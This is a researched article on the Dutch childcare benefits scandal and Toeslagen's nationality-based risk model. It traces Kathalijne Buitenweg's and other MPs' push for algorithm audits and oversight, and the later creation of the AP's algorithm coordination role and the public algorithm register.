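# Kathalijne Buitenweg and the Dutch algorithm watchdog

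## The childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm behind it

As a member of the Dutch House of Representatives for the green party GroenLinks from 2017 to 2021, Kathalijne Buitenweg pressed for outside checks on the algorithms that government bodies use to judge citizens. Most of the country came to understand the issue through the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

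An algorithm here means a set of rules, written by people or learned from data, that a computer follows to produce a score, selection or decision. Dutch agencies have used algorithms for risk profiling, which means scoring people or selecting them for checks based on characteristics that officials expect to predict error or fraud. The regulator closest to this work was the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018. The GDPR requires organisations to have a legal ground for processing personal data and to process it fairly. A government body's legal ground is usually that it needs the data for a public task, and the AP can fine it if that is untrue.

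### How the benefit worked

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can get back part of what they pay for registered childcare. Those with the lowest incomes recover up to 96% of the cost and those with the highest about a third, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the scandal. A division of the tax authority called Toeslagen ("Benefits") pays the money in advance and works out the final entitlement after the year ends. Anyone who received too much has to pay back the excess, and the poorest parents have the most to repay because they receive the most.

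Paying benefits first and checking claims later leaves room for honest mistakes and fraud. Politicians had wanted tougher controls since 2011. In the "Bulgarian fraud" that followed, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Toeslagen built its risk classification model in the same period.

### What the model did

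Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary responsible for benefits, explained the model to parliament on 26 November 2021 in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Toeslagen used it for childcare benefit and rent benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. The model ran once a month, just before payment, on all draft decisions waiting in the system.

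Staff had trained the software on thousands of applications that officials had already checked by hand and marked as correct or incorrect. The software used these examples to determine which characteristics were associated with errors and how heavily to weigh each one. The several dozen indicators included income, outstanding benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. If errors had been more common beyond ten kilometres, for example, the software set a threshold there. A small personal contribution to the childcare bill often raised the score considerably, while other indicator values lowered it.

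The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores, but sources differ on how many. In its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said they checked the top 100 each month. The ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, of April 2022, counted about 26,000 manual checks of childcare applications from 2014 to 2019, or more than 350 a month.

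The officials who received a file saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. New applicants could wait months for their first payment. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount, while any increase they had asked for stayed on hold. Amnesty wrote that selection led to the suspension of benefits, which describes what happened to new applicants better than what happened to existing recipients. An official, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to money. But if a parent failed to send a document, or Toeslagen mislaid it, the official could cut the benefit without good reason.

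The nationality indicator recorded whether an applicant held Dutch citizenship, and not holding it raised the score. Someone with a Dutch and a Turkish passport counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish among foreign nationalities. Van Huffelen attributed the indicator to the Bulgarian fraud and to staff's experience that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. The deputy national ombudsman questioned it in 2013 but, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design, though they could be in effect. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because citizenship no longer helped predict errors.

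The April 2022 analysis compared the parents whom officials checked with everyone who received childcare benefit. The figures cover 2015 to 2019.

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed (average) | 147 | 57 |
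| Age of citizen service number (median) | 2 years | 28 years |

Toeslagen used the age of a person's citizen service number, shown in the last row, to estimate how long he or she had been in the country, so this indicator, like nationality, carried information about origin. The ministry's analysts added that a selected parent would probably have stayed in the top group even if one characteristic had been different, because the others also raised the score. Removing nationality would therefore have left many single parents on low incomes in that group. The benefit itself partly explains the pattern, since low earners receive the largest sums and run the greatest risk of large repayments. Van Huffelen accepted that this was only a partial explanation and did not rule out bias in the model.

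### Recovery rules and manual investigations

A check by an official could ruin a family because of how Toeslagen applied the law on repayment, which came to be known as the "all or nothing" approach. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a personal contribution paid late or only in part, was enough for Toeslagen to reclaim everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty, Toeslagen also assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without looking into the case, if officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. These parents could not repay in instalments. Neither rule required an algorithm, and both would have applied equally to a parent whom an official had picked at random.

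Many parents got into trouble another way. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to go after people who organised fraud. The team often focused on childcare agencies, and Toeslagen then pulled the records of parents connected to the suspected agency. The tax authority says it did not use the model to choose these cases, although staff sometimes looked up the parents' scores.

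In these investigations, people rather than software introduced nationality as a criterion, by searching the databases for it. In 2014, after a fraud signal about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, Toeslagen requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit. The search returned 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit, including people who also had Dutch nationality.

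The model was one cause among several, and nobody has shown how many families' troubles began with it. Its role is also hard to separate from the manual work. The ministry's analysts found that Toeslagen had passed risk scores to the team that screened fraud signals, and had used them to help select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. Amnesty itself called the model a small but important part of the scandal. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, held cabinet, parliament and courts all responsible. Its many recommendations included a larger budget for the AP.

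### How many families, and how it came out

Figures for the number of victims depend on who is counted. Researchers often cite an estimate from the 2020 parliamentary investigation that the tax authority wrongly treated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. (The match with the number of manual checks above is a coincidence.) According to government figures that Amnesty cites, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of at least €30,000. The 42,000 may include people whose claims were not accepted, so it is not simply a correction of the earlier estimate.

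The National Ombudsman gave an early warning in August 2017 in a report on Toeslagen's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The wider public learned of the affair in 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, whose judges hear appeals in benefit cases, reversed its own earlier rulings and held that Toeslagen could and should drop the all-or-nothing approach. An advisory committee, which reported in November 2019 and March 2020, concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

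In July 2020 the House of Representatives set up a committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, to question those responsible under oath. The committee presented its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December 2020. It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. Within days the government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

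### What the AP found

The AP's own investigation began with a tip in April 2017 that Toeslagen kept records of second nationalities. When the AP asked about this, the director-general of the tax authority replied in July 2017 that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen did not admit until April 2019 that these statements were incorrect or incomplete.

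The AP reported on 17 July 2020 that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it did not need because Dutch nationality alone was enough for a claim. It had used citizenship as an indicator in the model. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. The AP judged the last two to be discriminatory as well as unlawful.

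In its reasoning on the model, it did not rule out all use of nationality by a benefits office. Foreigners can claim childcare benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so Toeslagen has to know something about their status. But whether applicants are Dutch does not determine whether they qualify, since a German registered with a Dutch municipality is entitled, as is a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit. Toeslagen could have asked whether the applicant met the lawful residence condition. Because this less intrusive indicator was available, the one it used was unnecessary and therefore had no legal ground. For the same reason, there was no objective justification for treating Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

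On 25 November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the minister of finance €2.75 million, a decision that became public on 7 December. The *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed €750,000 for the stored nationalities and €1 million for each of the two discriminatory uses. The legal maximum was €20 million, but the AP's own penalty rules normally capped fines for this type of breach at €750,000. The AP applied a higher penalty category to the two discriminatory uses. It weighed parents' dependence on the benefit, the duration and scale of the breaches, and the false statements of 2017, which had delayed its work. It thought the breaches had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people to some degree, and possibly more than a million. The minister did not dispute the findings.

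A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed on 12 April 2022 over the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a database in which the tax authority had recorded suspicions of fraud and other signals about at least 244,273 people. It had no legal ground for doing so, and the data were inaccurate and poorly secured. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), by the law firm Holla, lists both fines.

These serious findings came more than three years after the first tip, when Toeslagen had already dropped the citizenship indicator and stopped running the model. The AP has continued to scrutinise the tax authority since then. In August 2025 it asked the authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR's article on automated decisions, as the Ministerie van Financiën noted in *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

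In October 2021, Amnesty International went further than the AP and called the use of the model racial profiling. The government objected that looking at citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, which seems right. Its claim about the model's learning is weaker. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* described a "discriminatory loop" in which the self-learning software flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. But according to Van Huffelen, the citizenship indicator's weight fell over the years as more correct applications from non-Dutch parents entered the training examples, and the indicator's removal in 2018 fits that account. Amnesty also found that supervision had failed, partly because it was split among several bodies, and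 called for a public register of government algorithms, binding human rights assessments and comprehensive independent oversight.

### SyRI

The other system at the centre of the Dutch debate was SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which Buitenweg also took up in parliament. It combined files from different government bodies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, and had a legal basis from 2014. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. Municipalities and national agencies could jointly ask the Ministry of Social Affairs for a SyRI project, typically in one neighbourhood. A separate agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The ministry then decoded the matches, examined them and issued "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. It did not notify those people individually, and it kept the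 risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it.

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, with support from the trade union federation FNV. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that the law gave too little insight into the risk model for anyone, including the court, to check whether the intrusion was justified. They also found that nobody could rule out discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The claimants could win because the system could not be verified, without having to present a family that SyRI had wrongly accused. The state did not appeal.

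## What Buitenweg and GroenLinks asked for

Buitenweg wanted someone outside the agency using an algorithm to check it if it could seriously affect citizens, even if the government kept it secret. She began pressing for this in the spring of 2018, when few people had heard of the benefits scandal. But she did not ask for a new authority in her speeches, questions or motions from then until June 2020. Other members of parliament, from parties to her left and right, asked for one.

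### Who tests the secret models?

On 30 May 2018, five days after the GDPR took effect, the justice committee of the House met Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection. They discussed a 2016 report on big data by the WRR, a council of scholars that advises the government. The previous cabinet had answered the report with about ten action points, and Buitenweg started by asking which of them had led to anything.

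The cabinet insisted on keeping the risk models of SyRI, a fraud-detection system, secret. She asked who tested the models for bias if nobody outside could see them. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2018), the verbatim report of the meeting, she also objected that the system's purposes kept widening. She noted that the municipality of Capelle aan den IJssel now used it to encourage "spontaneous" compliance with the rules and to fight neighbourhood decay.

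She cited New York as an example of a better approach. The mayor there had set up a task force to examine the algorithms of the city's public services. By her account, scientists tested the algorithms, and the task force looked for discrimination by age, race, religion or citizenship. Buitenweg accepted that security sometimes rules out publication, but wanted another way of testing in those cases. She held that position for the next two years.

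Dekker had not heard of the New York task force but was willing to look at it. He agreed that government algorithms should be as transparent as possible, but said they often could not be, partly because ordinary citizens would struggle to understand the more complex ones, especially those that learn. The GDPR also allows governments to limit transparency for inspection and enforcement, which he thought covered SyRI. He added that regulators and judges could be expected to know enough to test such systems.

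Buitenweg told him this was not good enough. Well over a year earlier, the cabinet had made it an action point to find out how regulators and courts could get sufficient insight into algorithms. She also did not see why people should have to go to court to learn how a municipality had reached a decision about them. Dekker promised her an overview of progress on all the action points.

That day Buitenweg also questioned the usual reassurance that a human being, not an algorithm, takes the decision. She asked how substantial the human part had to be, and gave the example of screening air passengers' booking data, where being picked out at the airport every time is a burden, whoever takes the final decision. Dekker replied that profiling by group characteristics always requires human intervention, if only to weed out false hits. The benefits scandal later illustrated the problem. Toeslagen met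 Dekker's condition, but its officials worked without seeing the scores, so their involvement could not have exposed the citizenship indicator.

### The motions of June 2018

A week later the House held a short plenary debate so that members could table motions, requests to the government that carry political weight but are not law. Kees Verhoeven of D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, had written two on algorithms, and Buitenweg signed both. The texts of both motions are in the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*.

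The broader motion, which Van Nispen of the Socialist Party also signed, covered every government algorithm with a considerable impact on citizens. It asked the government to aim to publish how these algorithms work, their source code and the data files behind them. If there were weighty reasons not to publish, the government was to carry out a technical audit for unintended discrimination and other harm, and publish the result. The other motion asked for the same openness and audit for SyRI in particular.

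Buitenweg's remark about "a kind of committee" came in an exchange with Middendorp of the VVD, the prime minister's conservative-liberal party. Middendorp had called foreign algorithms that discriminate by skin colour despicable and said the Netherlands would never do such a thing. She asked whether he was certain that skin colour played no part in Dutch algorithms, and he said he hoped so. She then asked whether his party would help to have all of them tested, particularly in security, and suggested a committee for those that could not be examined in public. Middendorp replied that this more or less repeated Verhoeven's motion.

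At the time, Toeslagen was scoring parents on whether they held Dutch citizenship, and it continued to do so until October. Citizenship, though distinct from skin colour, is one of the characteristics on Buitenweg's New York list. An audit of the model would have had a good chance of finding the indicator. Just asking the tax authority had not worked, since it gave the AP false answers in 2017.

Dekker's main objection to the broad motion was that if the tax authority published the formulas it uses to pick out unusual tax returns, dishonest taxpayers would adapt to them. He also expected an enormous workload, because government algorithms range from simple decision trees to artificial intelligence. He offered to write a letter on the consequences and to look into some form of quality test for algorithms that had to stay secret. Verhoeven, with the agreement of Buitenweg and Van Nispen, deferred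 the motion.

SyRI was the responsibility of another member of the government, so Dekker asked Verhoeven to defer that motion too and said he would otherwise advise the House against it. Verhoeven would not promise to wait, because he thought the issue had dragged on long enough. A court ruling, rather than a parliamentary audit, decided the matter in February 2020.

Buitenweg also tabled her own motion, asking the government to study wider possibilities for collective court cases. She did so because the WRR had pointed out that the right to complain depended heavily on individual harm, while large data projects affect society as a whole. Dekker accepted the motion without a vote, which was easy for him because his ministry had already arranged for Tilburg University to research the question. The civil rights groups' later victory over SyRI showed that the idea was sound.

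### Reasons for decisions, and algorithms in companies

Dekker wrote to the House about the transparency of government algorithms, but Buitenweg was not persuaded. On 29 May 2019 she sent him written questions, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2019), about decisions that a computer makes by applying fixed rules. Such rules are a simpler kind of algorithm than the learning model at Toeslagen.

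Buitenweg summarised the minister's view as being that such algorithms are mostly a one-to-one translation of laws and policy rules, so publishing them adds nothing. In response, she cited an article by Matthijs van Kempen, who argued that the analyst who turns the legal text into rules a computer can execute also chooses their order and makes other design choices that affect the outcome. The Council of State had also warned that rules in ordinary language often cannot be translated one-to-one. Buitenweg asked whether the government should therefore publish these choices as part of its duty to give reasons for a decision. She suggested that people could then object and appeal more effectively, because they would know which data had led to which result.

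Her next two motions dealt with companies. The cabinet considered it unacceptable for a company to refuse goods or services to groups of people purely on the basis of an algorithm, but thought a company might ask some groups for extra information beforehand. In the first motion, *Motie van het lid Buitenweg* of 25 June 2019, Buitenweg (2019) pointed out that this extra hurdle could itself be indirect discrimination, and asked the government to investigate how to prevent it. Parents whom Toeslagen selected faced much the same hurdle when officials asked them for documents.

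A year later, on 4 June 2020, Buitenweg asked the government in *Motie van het lid Buitenweg* (2020) to map the risks of far-reaching AI algorithms in the private sector. By then the government had guidelines for its own algorithms and was working on an impact assessment, a structured review of risks before use. She wanted to know how far companies could adopt both while they waited for European legislation. The published text of a Dutch motion does not include the vote, so these two motions show what she wanted but not what the House decided.

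### The calls for a supervisor

On the day Buitenweg sent her questions about automated decisions, Verhoeven and Van der Molen of the CDA, both members of coalition parties, submitted a motion that led more directly to the debate about a watchdog. In *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) wrote that government bodies everywhere were using algorithms without understanding or control of them. They asked for a guideline with an impact analysis of both data and algorithm, and for the government to work out a proposal for supervision.

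The wording left open whether a new body or an existing regulator with a clearer task would do the supervising. In September, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) followed up with another *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, which noted that the House had declared support for independent supervision and that the cabinet was drafting a proposal. They wanted the proposal to include a duty to report far-reaching algorithms, because the government did not have a good view of which ones its own agencies were using.

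Middendorp (2019), who had dismissed Buitenweg's question a year earlier, set out a more explicit plan for a separate supervisor in *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("Human grip on algorithms"). He modelled it on risk management in finance and on annual reporting. Public and private organisations would report on their high-risk algorithms, the possible harm to people, their internal controls and the results, and outside parties such as accountants would monitor them. A public algorithm supervisor would enforce the reporting and help government bodies share knowledge, while the existing regulators kept their responsibilities. He expected the supervisor to be small and wanted a task force to work out the details.

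Middendorp's supervisor would have checked less than the audits Buitenweg had supported. He opposed a general duty to publish source code, citing security, privacy, trade secrets and the risk that people would game the rules. He argued that checking every algorithm in advance would take an enormous number of staff and would not work for systems whose rules change as they learn. He preferred that the supervisor examine results afterwards and concentrate on the riskiest cases. This was a serious answer to Dekker's point about workload. Its weakness is that it relies first on the organisation's own report, so Toeslagen would have had to recognise its model as a risk before anyone else looked at it.

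By the end of 2019, Buitenweg had not explicitly asked for a new supervisor, although a member of the largest governing party had.

### March 2020: powers that nobody seemed to use

Buitenweg came closest to addressing the question of institutions on 12 March 2020, in a debate on artificial intelligence with Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs. She spoke for GroenLinks, though the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020) also lists her as chair of the temporary committee on the Digital Future, one of the six committees that held the meeting. Van Dam, a CDA member, had advocated a separate committee on digital matters in the 2018 debate.

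She said that many bodies seemed to have the power to examine algorithms, but that she did not yet see them doing so in practice. She asked, for instance, whether the AP visited companies to find out if their algorithms discriminated.

It was Öztürk of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, who asked for a separate algorithm supervisor to protect human rights. He doubted that the AP could manage alone. The new body would examine the government's use of AI before and after its introduction. Öztürk also asked whether the tax authority had used algorithms in the childcare benefits affair, which the AP answered in its investigation report four months later.

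Keijzer argued against a single watchdog. She said AI had become a general-purpose technology used in every sector, so one supervisor would have to understand them all as well as the software, and would grow into a "moloch" of an organisation. She added that the country already had many regulators, including the AP for privacy and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for equal treatment.

Buitenweg, who had worked at the Institute, said she was not aware that it examined algorithms, and asked whether either body really examined how they worked. Keijzer answered that the Institute would have to study the subject once somebody complained. Buitenweg replied that people often do not know that an algorithm has disadvantaged them, and asked what anyone could do without a complaint. The state secretary called this a very interesting discussion and moved on to glasses with built-in facial recognition.

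In her closing remarks, Buitenweg tried again and suggested mandatory certification for high-risk AI. She compared the situation with the financial world, where products that nobody understood had caused great trouble. Öztürk also cited finance, but he argued that algorithms should have a specialised regulator because the financial sector has one. His comparison does not fully answer Keijzer's objection, because algorithms, unlike finance, are not a sector. The AP is a better counterexample, since it supervises the use of personal data everywhere, from hospitals to tax offices, and has not become a moloch.

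### The case against a separate watchdog

The interior ministry already had a study on this question, prompted by the supervision motion of May 2019 and Middendorp's paper and completed on 25 November 2019. The cabinet sent it to parliament in April 2020, a month after the debate with Keijzer. For the study, *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid*, Frissen, Van Eck and Drouen (2019) spent eight weeks reading the law and interviewing regulators and academics, mainly about central government. They advised against a separate supervisor for the time being.

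The researchers argued that an agency uses an algorithm to carry out a legal task, such as granting rent benefit, and that some regulator already oversees that task and may therefore inspect the algorithm too. They found no legal gap in these responsibilities, and in places several regulators oversaw different aspects of the same subject.

The regulators' investigative powers were sufficient too. Dutch administrative law requires everyone to give a regulator all the cooperation it can reasonably demand, including access to software from a private supplier that wants to protect its intellectual property. Some of the regulators said that refusing access could by itself justify a negative verdict.

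Context was the other main consideration. To judge an algorithm, a regulator needs to know why the agency chose it, what officials do with the result and when a citizen can deal with a person. A specialist algorithm regulator would have the technical skill but would be less familiar with the agency's work.

The benefits case supports this, because the AP's verdict on the citizenship indicator depended on the rules for childcare benefit rather than the software. It also supports the claim about powers, because the AP reached its findings under existing law.

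Frissen and colleagues found that none of the regulators they examined did structural research into government algorithms, and called the effort so far "rudimentary". Most had gone no further than exploring the subject and drafting a vision. The exceptions were the central government's audit service, which was developing a method of investigation, and the Court of Audit, which had examined learning algorithms at the tax authority. The Institute for Human Rights and the National Ombudsman lacked the staff and facilities to analyse systems themselves, and the justice inspectorate said it would need extra money. The researchers found no national platform where regulators regularly shared what they knew about algorithms.

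Buitenweg's suspicion in March 2020 was therefore correct, and it was exactly right about the Institute for Human Rights, which Keijzer had named as one of the existing safeguards. She and the researchers agreed that the regulators had the powers but hardly used them.

It is odd, then, that the researchers gave the limited practice so far as one reason not to appoint a separate supervisor. Presumably they thought the regulators had only just begun and deserved time, which would explain why they recommended a review after two years. But the subject was not new, which weakens the case for waiting. By the researchers' own account, scholars had proposed a body to review automated government decisions as early as 2000, and the academic work had changed nothing in practice. More time would also do little to help a regulator that lacks staff.

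The benefits case shows the same weakness. The AP had all the powers it needed, but it began investigating only after a tip and finished too late to stop the model. Buitenweg had asked who would investigate when nobody had complained, and the study did not name a regulator. Its answer, "no legal gap", is a good reply to a different claim, that regulators are not allowed to investigate.

Frissen and colleagues did recommend that an outside party periodically examine agencies' algorithms, covering their design, how they work and whether they still serve their purpose. This was close to the audits in the 2018 motion, which also required the government to publish the results. Frissen and colleagues also proposed a legal duty of care, requiring each agency to show that its algorithms were lawful, fair, accurate and explainable. These measures could have met much of Buitenweg's demand without a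 new institution, if someone independent made sure the audits took place.

### After the scandal

In January 2021, the month the cabinet fell, GroenLinks leader Jesse Klaver tabled a motion for a register of government algorithms. The motion took up the part of the 2018 demand about openness. A register shows outsiders which algorithms exist and what they are for, but somebody still has to test them.

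Buitenweg left the House in 2021, two years before the AP took on its coordinating role, and moved to the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and hears appeals. She was an early and persistent critic of the gap in supervision that this role was meant to fill. But Middendorp and Öztürk proposed the separate algorithm supervisor, and Verhoeven and Van der Molen made the 2019 request for a plan of supervision.

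## How the coordinating role and the algorithm register work

In January 2023, the Dutch government made an existing organisation, the AP, the country's algorithm supervisor. In this coordinating role, the AP looks for risks across sectors and helps other regulators work together, while those regulators still handle inspections and penalties. The government had opened the algorithm register in December 2022. It is a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use.

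### From policy agenda to supervisor

The cabinet that fell over the benefits scandal saw no need for a new body. On 10 June 2021, as caretaker, it sent parliament a policy agenda on algorithms (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2021). The four signatories included Dekker and Keijzer, who had both debated the subject with Buitenweg. The agenda drew on the work of a group of officials the cabinet had formed in response to Middendorp's paper. Middendorp had wanted a task force to work out the details of a supervisor, but the officials listed open questions and existing initiatives instead. The cabinet concluded that supervision of government algorithms was somewhat fragmented in practice but had no legal gaps. It promised closer cooperation between regulators and another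 review in 2022.

Four months later, on 28 October 2021, Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons (2021) made a firmer request in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.* They asked the government to have algorithms checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and to strengthen the watchdog function at existing regulators so that someone intervenes when rights are violated. Van Baarle belonged to DENK, the party on whose behalf Öztürk had requested a separate supervisor in March 2020. The motion still called for intervention, but not for a new institution.

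The next government's coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 used the same three tests. It promised checks for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and an algorithm supervisor responsible for them. The budget annex assigned the money to the AP. This largely settled that the supervisor would sit there, although its tasks had not yet been worked out.

That job fell to Alexandra van Huffelen, who had explained the Toeslagen model to parliament in 2021 and was now state secretary for digitalisation. When she met the House on 22 March 2022, Rajkowski of the VVD argued that the AP should not do the work alone, because AI affects every sector. Van Huffelen replied that the AP was open to this and would hold sessions with other regulators and experts (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). On 7 October, she announced that the supervisor would start in 2023 with tasks that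 needed no new legal powers (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). Parliament would have to legislate later for any new powers.

### Why coordination, and why the AP

Van Huffelen set out the tasks and the reasoning on 22 December 2022 in another letter titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). Her ministry had consulted regulators, academics, companies and civil society groups, and many of the experts said there could not be a single regulator for all algorithms. As Frissen and colleagues had argued in 2019, the effect of an algorithm depends on where and how an organisation uses it. For example, the financial markets authority already dealt with algorithms on the capital markets,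 and the health inspectorate with those in medical care.

This is a good argument for leaving inspection to regulators who know the sector, provided they do inspect. The ministry itself said that some regulators paid a great deal of attention to algorithms and others paid little or none. Van Huffelen answered that a coordinator could spread knowledge from the regulators that had it to those that did not, and could notice subjects they had all missed.

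The case for choosing the AP was more practical. Van Huffelen expected its existing work under the GDPR to help with the new task. The arrangement is somewhat awkward because the AP is independent, but its client for this task is the interior ministry, which also coordinates the government's digital policy.

The experts had little enthusiasm for a complaints desk, which they thought would add to a "jungle" of places where citizens can already complain. They also saw little use for a shared database of complaints and warnings, partly because of the cost. The consultancy Privacy Company, which the ministry hired to work out options, included periodic audits of algorithms in its *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022). Buitenweg had supported audits in 2018, and Frissen and colleagues had recommended them, but Van Huffelen did not make them one of the supervisor's goals. The goals she chose were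 to identify and analyse risks across sectors, to improve cooperation between regulators, and to arrive at a shared explanation of the rules.

### What the DCA does

The AP set up a department for this work, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA). It gathers "signals", or indications that algorithms may be causing harm, from other regulators, interest groups, researchers and others working on the subject. The ministry also wanted the DCA to be visible enough for citizens and organisations to report signals to it themselves.

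Experts had pointed out during the consultation, much as Buitenweg had in 2020, that citizens see only the outcome of a decision, not the algorithm behind it. Combining signals partly addresses this, since several weak indications from different agencies may reveal a pattern that no individual could have complained about. But the DCA may have nothing to combine if an agency does not realise that its model is unfair and the people it selects do not know that the model exists.

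The DCA could build on existing groups for cooperation. Regulators had been exchanging cases in an informal working group on AI since 2020, together with the central government's audit service and the Court of Audit. There was also a platform for digital regulators. In January 2023, Van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing opposition party, complained that she could hardly find out what the platform did and that it had no website. Van Huffelen assured her that it was active. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, reported that the AP was supposed to assist the existing regulators without hindering them.

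On 7 November 2023, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (2023), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, jointly proposed how to divide the coordination of supervision under the coming AI Act. The inspectorate would coordinate where AI fell under existing product supervision, and the AP would coordinate where high-risk AI mainly threatened fundamental rights and other public values.

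The AP also issues guidance. Computable reported that at the launch the AP was still working on norms for algorithms that process personal data, and on a "transparency statement" in which organisations could explain how their model reaches a result. Organisations that develop or use AI systems must by law make sure that their staff know enough about them, and the AP's second guide to AI literacy, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), explains what steps they can take. Such guidance helps organisations that want to comply, but it does not identify those that fail to.

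### The reports, and what happens to a warning

The DCA's best-known product is a report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands, published about twice a year. Each edition combines an overview of risks and policy with chapters on particular subjects. The third edition, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), covered how AI affects the supply of information in a democracy, democratic control over AI systems, and systems that profile and select people. The sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), covered recruitment, where both employers and applicants increasingly use AI and some companies have virtual recruiters conduct video interviews. In *In het kort*, a short version of one edition, the AP warned that AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, make control both more important and more difficult.

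The profiling chapter of the 2024 report also covered random samples, which bear directly on the Toeslagen case. An agency that checks only the highest-scoring applications does not learn how many errors it would have found among the rest, so it cannot tell how well the model works. Checking some applications at random gives it a basis for comparison.

For the chapter on democratic control, the AP had studied municipalities and found that algorithms, and therefore the people who develop them, increasingly determined decisions that officials used to make using their own judgement, for instance in welfare. Several safeguards for democratic control were missing. In a position paper with advice based on these findings, the AP called knowing which algorithms are in use a basic condition for democratic control (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In another version of the paper, it also asked for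 enough staff, money for independent periodic checks, and access to independent expertise for elected representatives (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

Warnings like these reach the government mostly through parliament. The AP published its fourth report on 12 February 2025. On 23 April the House committee on digital affairs asked the cabinet to respond, and the state secretary, by then part of a caretaker cabinet, did so on 21 August (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). More than six months had passed since the report, which is slow for a system that the government designed to pick up risks as early as possible.

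The AP can be much more direct when it acts under the GDPR than in a DCA report, which isn't backed by the same powers. That same month it asked the tax authority, which it had already fined twice, for the plan to test its selection tools.

### What the register contains

The outgoing cabinet had answered Klaver's motion for a register by promising only a trial. In the debate of March 2022, Kauthar Bouchallikh, who now spoke for GroenLinks on digital affairs, called for a public national register. Amsterdam and Rotterdam already had their own, and she argued that the risk of being disadvantaged by an algorithm should not depend on where a person lives. Van Huffelen had no timetable then, but a first version went online in December.

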